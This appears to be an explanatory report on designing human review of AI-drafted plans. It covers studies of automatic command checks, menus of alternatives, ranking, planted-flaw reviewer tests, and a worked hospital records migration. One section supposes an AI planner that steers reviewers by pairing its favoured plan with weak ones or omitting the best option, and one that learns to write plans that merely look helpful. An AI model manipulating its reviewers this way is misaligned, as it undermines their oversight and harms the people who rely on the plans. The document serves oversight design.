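An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused only six commands that the automatic check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Anthropic published these figures to support making the automatic check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful with their own files.

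*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced the time per task by 13.54% compared with confirming it only at the end. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

### Alternatives from the same planner

*Agentic Path Maps* also reports an experiment on showing several alternatives. Forty-eight people with some statistical training estimated the answers to two research questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. They then saw AI-generated analyses of the data and gave new estimates. They saw a single analysis for one question and, for the other, three or nine analyses that differed in choices such as the statistical method.

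People moved less toward extreme results when they saw several analyses. Their weight of advice, which measures this movement, was 0.28 lower (uncertainty range 0.15 to 0.41). They also spent 138 seconds longer and found the material more complex. Seeing nine analyses instead of three may have lowered the weight by another 0.08, but the data are also consistent with no reduction.

The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of showing several analyses, because the single analysis always had the highest or lowest result, while the sets of three and nine always included the middle result. A more typical single analysis would have misled people less. But the experiment also gives a reason to show alternatives. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the analysis.

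Human experts had listed the choices that distinguished these analyses. A planner that writes its own alternatives may repeat the same mistake in all of them. Suppose each plan has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one of three plans is sound is 99%. But if there is a 15% chance of a flaw that affects all three, and the remaining flaws are independent, that chance is only 85%. Two extra plans then raise coverage, as used in the menu-accuracy identity, from 80% to 85%.

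### A planner that favors an outcome

Most experiments on decision aids assume that the aid makes mistakes but doesn't steer people toward a particular result. An AI planner might steer them because of its training, its owner's instructions or text planted on a website. It could place the plan it favors beside two weak ones or leave out the strongest alternative. A longer menu offers little protection if the same planner writes every option.

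Steering could also arise without anyone intending it. Developers often train models on people's preferences, but *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) found a mismatch between the plans people preferred and the plans that helped them answer multi-step questions. A planner trained to win approval might therefore get better at writing plans that look helpful, whether or not they are.

The closest experiment concerns manipulative websites. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants fell for manipulative designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks when supervising an agent. They often protected themselves by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. However, someone reading a menu of plans can't see a plan that the planner left out, as they could see a misleading button on a page.

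### Design rules

One plan is enough when a person can easily check or undo it. This fits the maze experiments, where people caught more errors when a drawn path made checking fast. The evidence for easy checking is fairly good but comes from an artificial task, and the point about undoing a plan is common sense.

When the choice depends on competing aims, two or three plans are better than one. There is moderate evidence that alternatives reduce reliance on an extreme result. The evidence for stopping at three is weak, based on the small difference between three and nine analyses and the fact that more plans take longer to read. The plans should differ in their main assumptions, since three versions of one idea take longer to read without adding much coverage.

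The AI planner should rank its plans only if people agree on the aims and the planner has a good record on similar tasks. Otherwise, the screen can list the plans in random order and show the planner's recommendation after the person has chosen. This rule draws on the battlefield experiment, where wrong advice did harm even when the ranked list contained every option, and on the mathematical model in which anchoring cancels the benefit of a menu. The rule has only moderate support, because neither the experiment nor the model compared the same plans with and without a ranking.

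Every menu should include "none of these", with a space to say what is missing. In the image-labeling experiment, people shown ten wrong labels did worse than people shown none, even though they could search for others. The case for this rule is mostly logical, since people who must choose from the menu will make a mistake if every plan is flawed. Experiments on such binding menus provide some evidence against the rule, but it was known how often those menus included the correct answer, which is seldom known for a menu of plans.

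Doing nothing should be listed as a full option, with its own drawbacks and risks. Physicians in two similar experiments responded in opposite ways to extra alternatives, so it isn't clear whether a longer menu makes people more or less likely to keep what they have. The reason for including it is therefore completeness rather than a measured benefit.

People should state their aims before they see any plan. The aquarium tasks show why, but the support is indirect because those studies didn't compare plans with and without stated aims. Describing aims also takes effort, and the model by Dong and colleagues suggests that a partial description with a few options can work better than a complete one.

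Asking the person for her own sketch makes sense when she knows the field and has time, but the evidence for this is weak. The investment study by Reicherts and colleagues had only 21 participants, and comments on people's own plans led to only slightly better outcomes than recommendations did. The planner should draft its own plans before it receives the sketch, because the AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues often repeated the physician's ideas.

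Predicted consequences should appear on a separate part of the screen from the recommendation. The Kentucky bail study provides strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information about risk, though it examined judges' bail decisions rather than the approval of plans. Each prediction also needs a source that the reader can check. In the loan experiment, predicted outcomes from the same model that made the recommendations didn't help people reject its mistakes.

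People should approve steps that are hard to reverse before they are taken, and automatic checks should handle most other steps. Anthropic's test supports this fairly well, though Anthropic has an interest in the result.

Finally, an organization should test its reviewers with plans that contain known flaws, and block those plans from running. There is good evidence that this exposes weak review, but less that it improves it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Practice could explain part of this gain. The effect of a single visible failure may also fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 defects right after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and the second figure comes from six people.

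A test of whether reviewers catch flaws planted in AI-drafted plans also needs sound plans, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. It needs many trials too, because a reviewer who catches three of five planted flaws could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A good score doesn't guarantee protection against an AI planner that steers the reviewer, because the flaws in its plans may not resemble the planted ones.

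### Moving a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital asks an AI planner how to move its patient records to a new system. The old system stores some allergies in a coded list and others in typed notes. The planner missed the notes, so all its plans copy only the list.

The first version of the approval screen shows a single recommendation:

> Recommended: switch the whole hospital in one weekend.
>
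> 1. Copy the records on Friday night.
> 2. Check that both systems hold the same number of records.
> 3. Turn off the old system on Saturday.
> 4. Open the new system on Sunday.
>
> Approve / Reject

This screen tends to hide the trade-off. The emergency department would have no electronic records for 14 hours, though a slower move would avoid most of that outage. A manager could find every step reasonable without realizing that the plan favored low cost over a short interruption.

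The second version shows a ranked menu:

> 1. Switch the whole hospital in one weekend (recommended)
> 2. Switch one department at a time over four months
> 3. Use both systems for six weeks, then turn off the old one
>
> Approve 1 / Approve 2 / Approve 3

Showing managers all three plans makes the trade-off easier to see, but it doesn't make the flaw they share any easier to spot. Managers will probably compare the plans on the points where they differ, so they may miss that all three omit the allergies recorded in the notes, which makes even the best plan dangerous.

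The third version compares predicted consequences without recommending a plan:

| | One weekend | By department | Both systems | Keep the old system for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $2.6 million | $3.1 million | $0.8 million |
| Longest time without electronic records | 14 hours | 2 hours | None | None |
| Records copied incorrectly | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | None copied |

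> Choose a plan / None of these (say what is missing)

This format tends to hide consequences that have no row and errors in the predictions. Nurses would have to enter every drug dose twice while both systems were running, and a missed entry could lead someone to give a second dose. The 0.1% figure is also wrong, because the planner counted only the information it had tried to copy.

The third screen is the best starting point under these rules, but the hospital should prepare before anyone sees it. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists could first write down what the move must achieve, for example that nobody gives a drug without seeing the patient's allergies. That requirement gives someone a reason to ask where the old system stores allergies. The managers would then choose from the table and record their reasons before seeing the planner's recommendation.

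A trial copy would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the planner's predictions. A pharmacist could randomly pick 200 patients with known allergies and compare their records in the two systems. If one in 20 has an allergy that appears only in the notes, about ten of the 200 would have an allergy missing from the new system.

The managers should see the results of the trial copy and then give a separate approval before anyone turns off the old system. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even with its automatic check. The hospital could also test the managers beforehand with a draft that turns off the old system before anyone has checked the backup. If they approve that draft, the hospital should add a technical lock that keeps the old system running until the backup passes a test.
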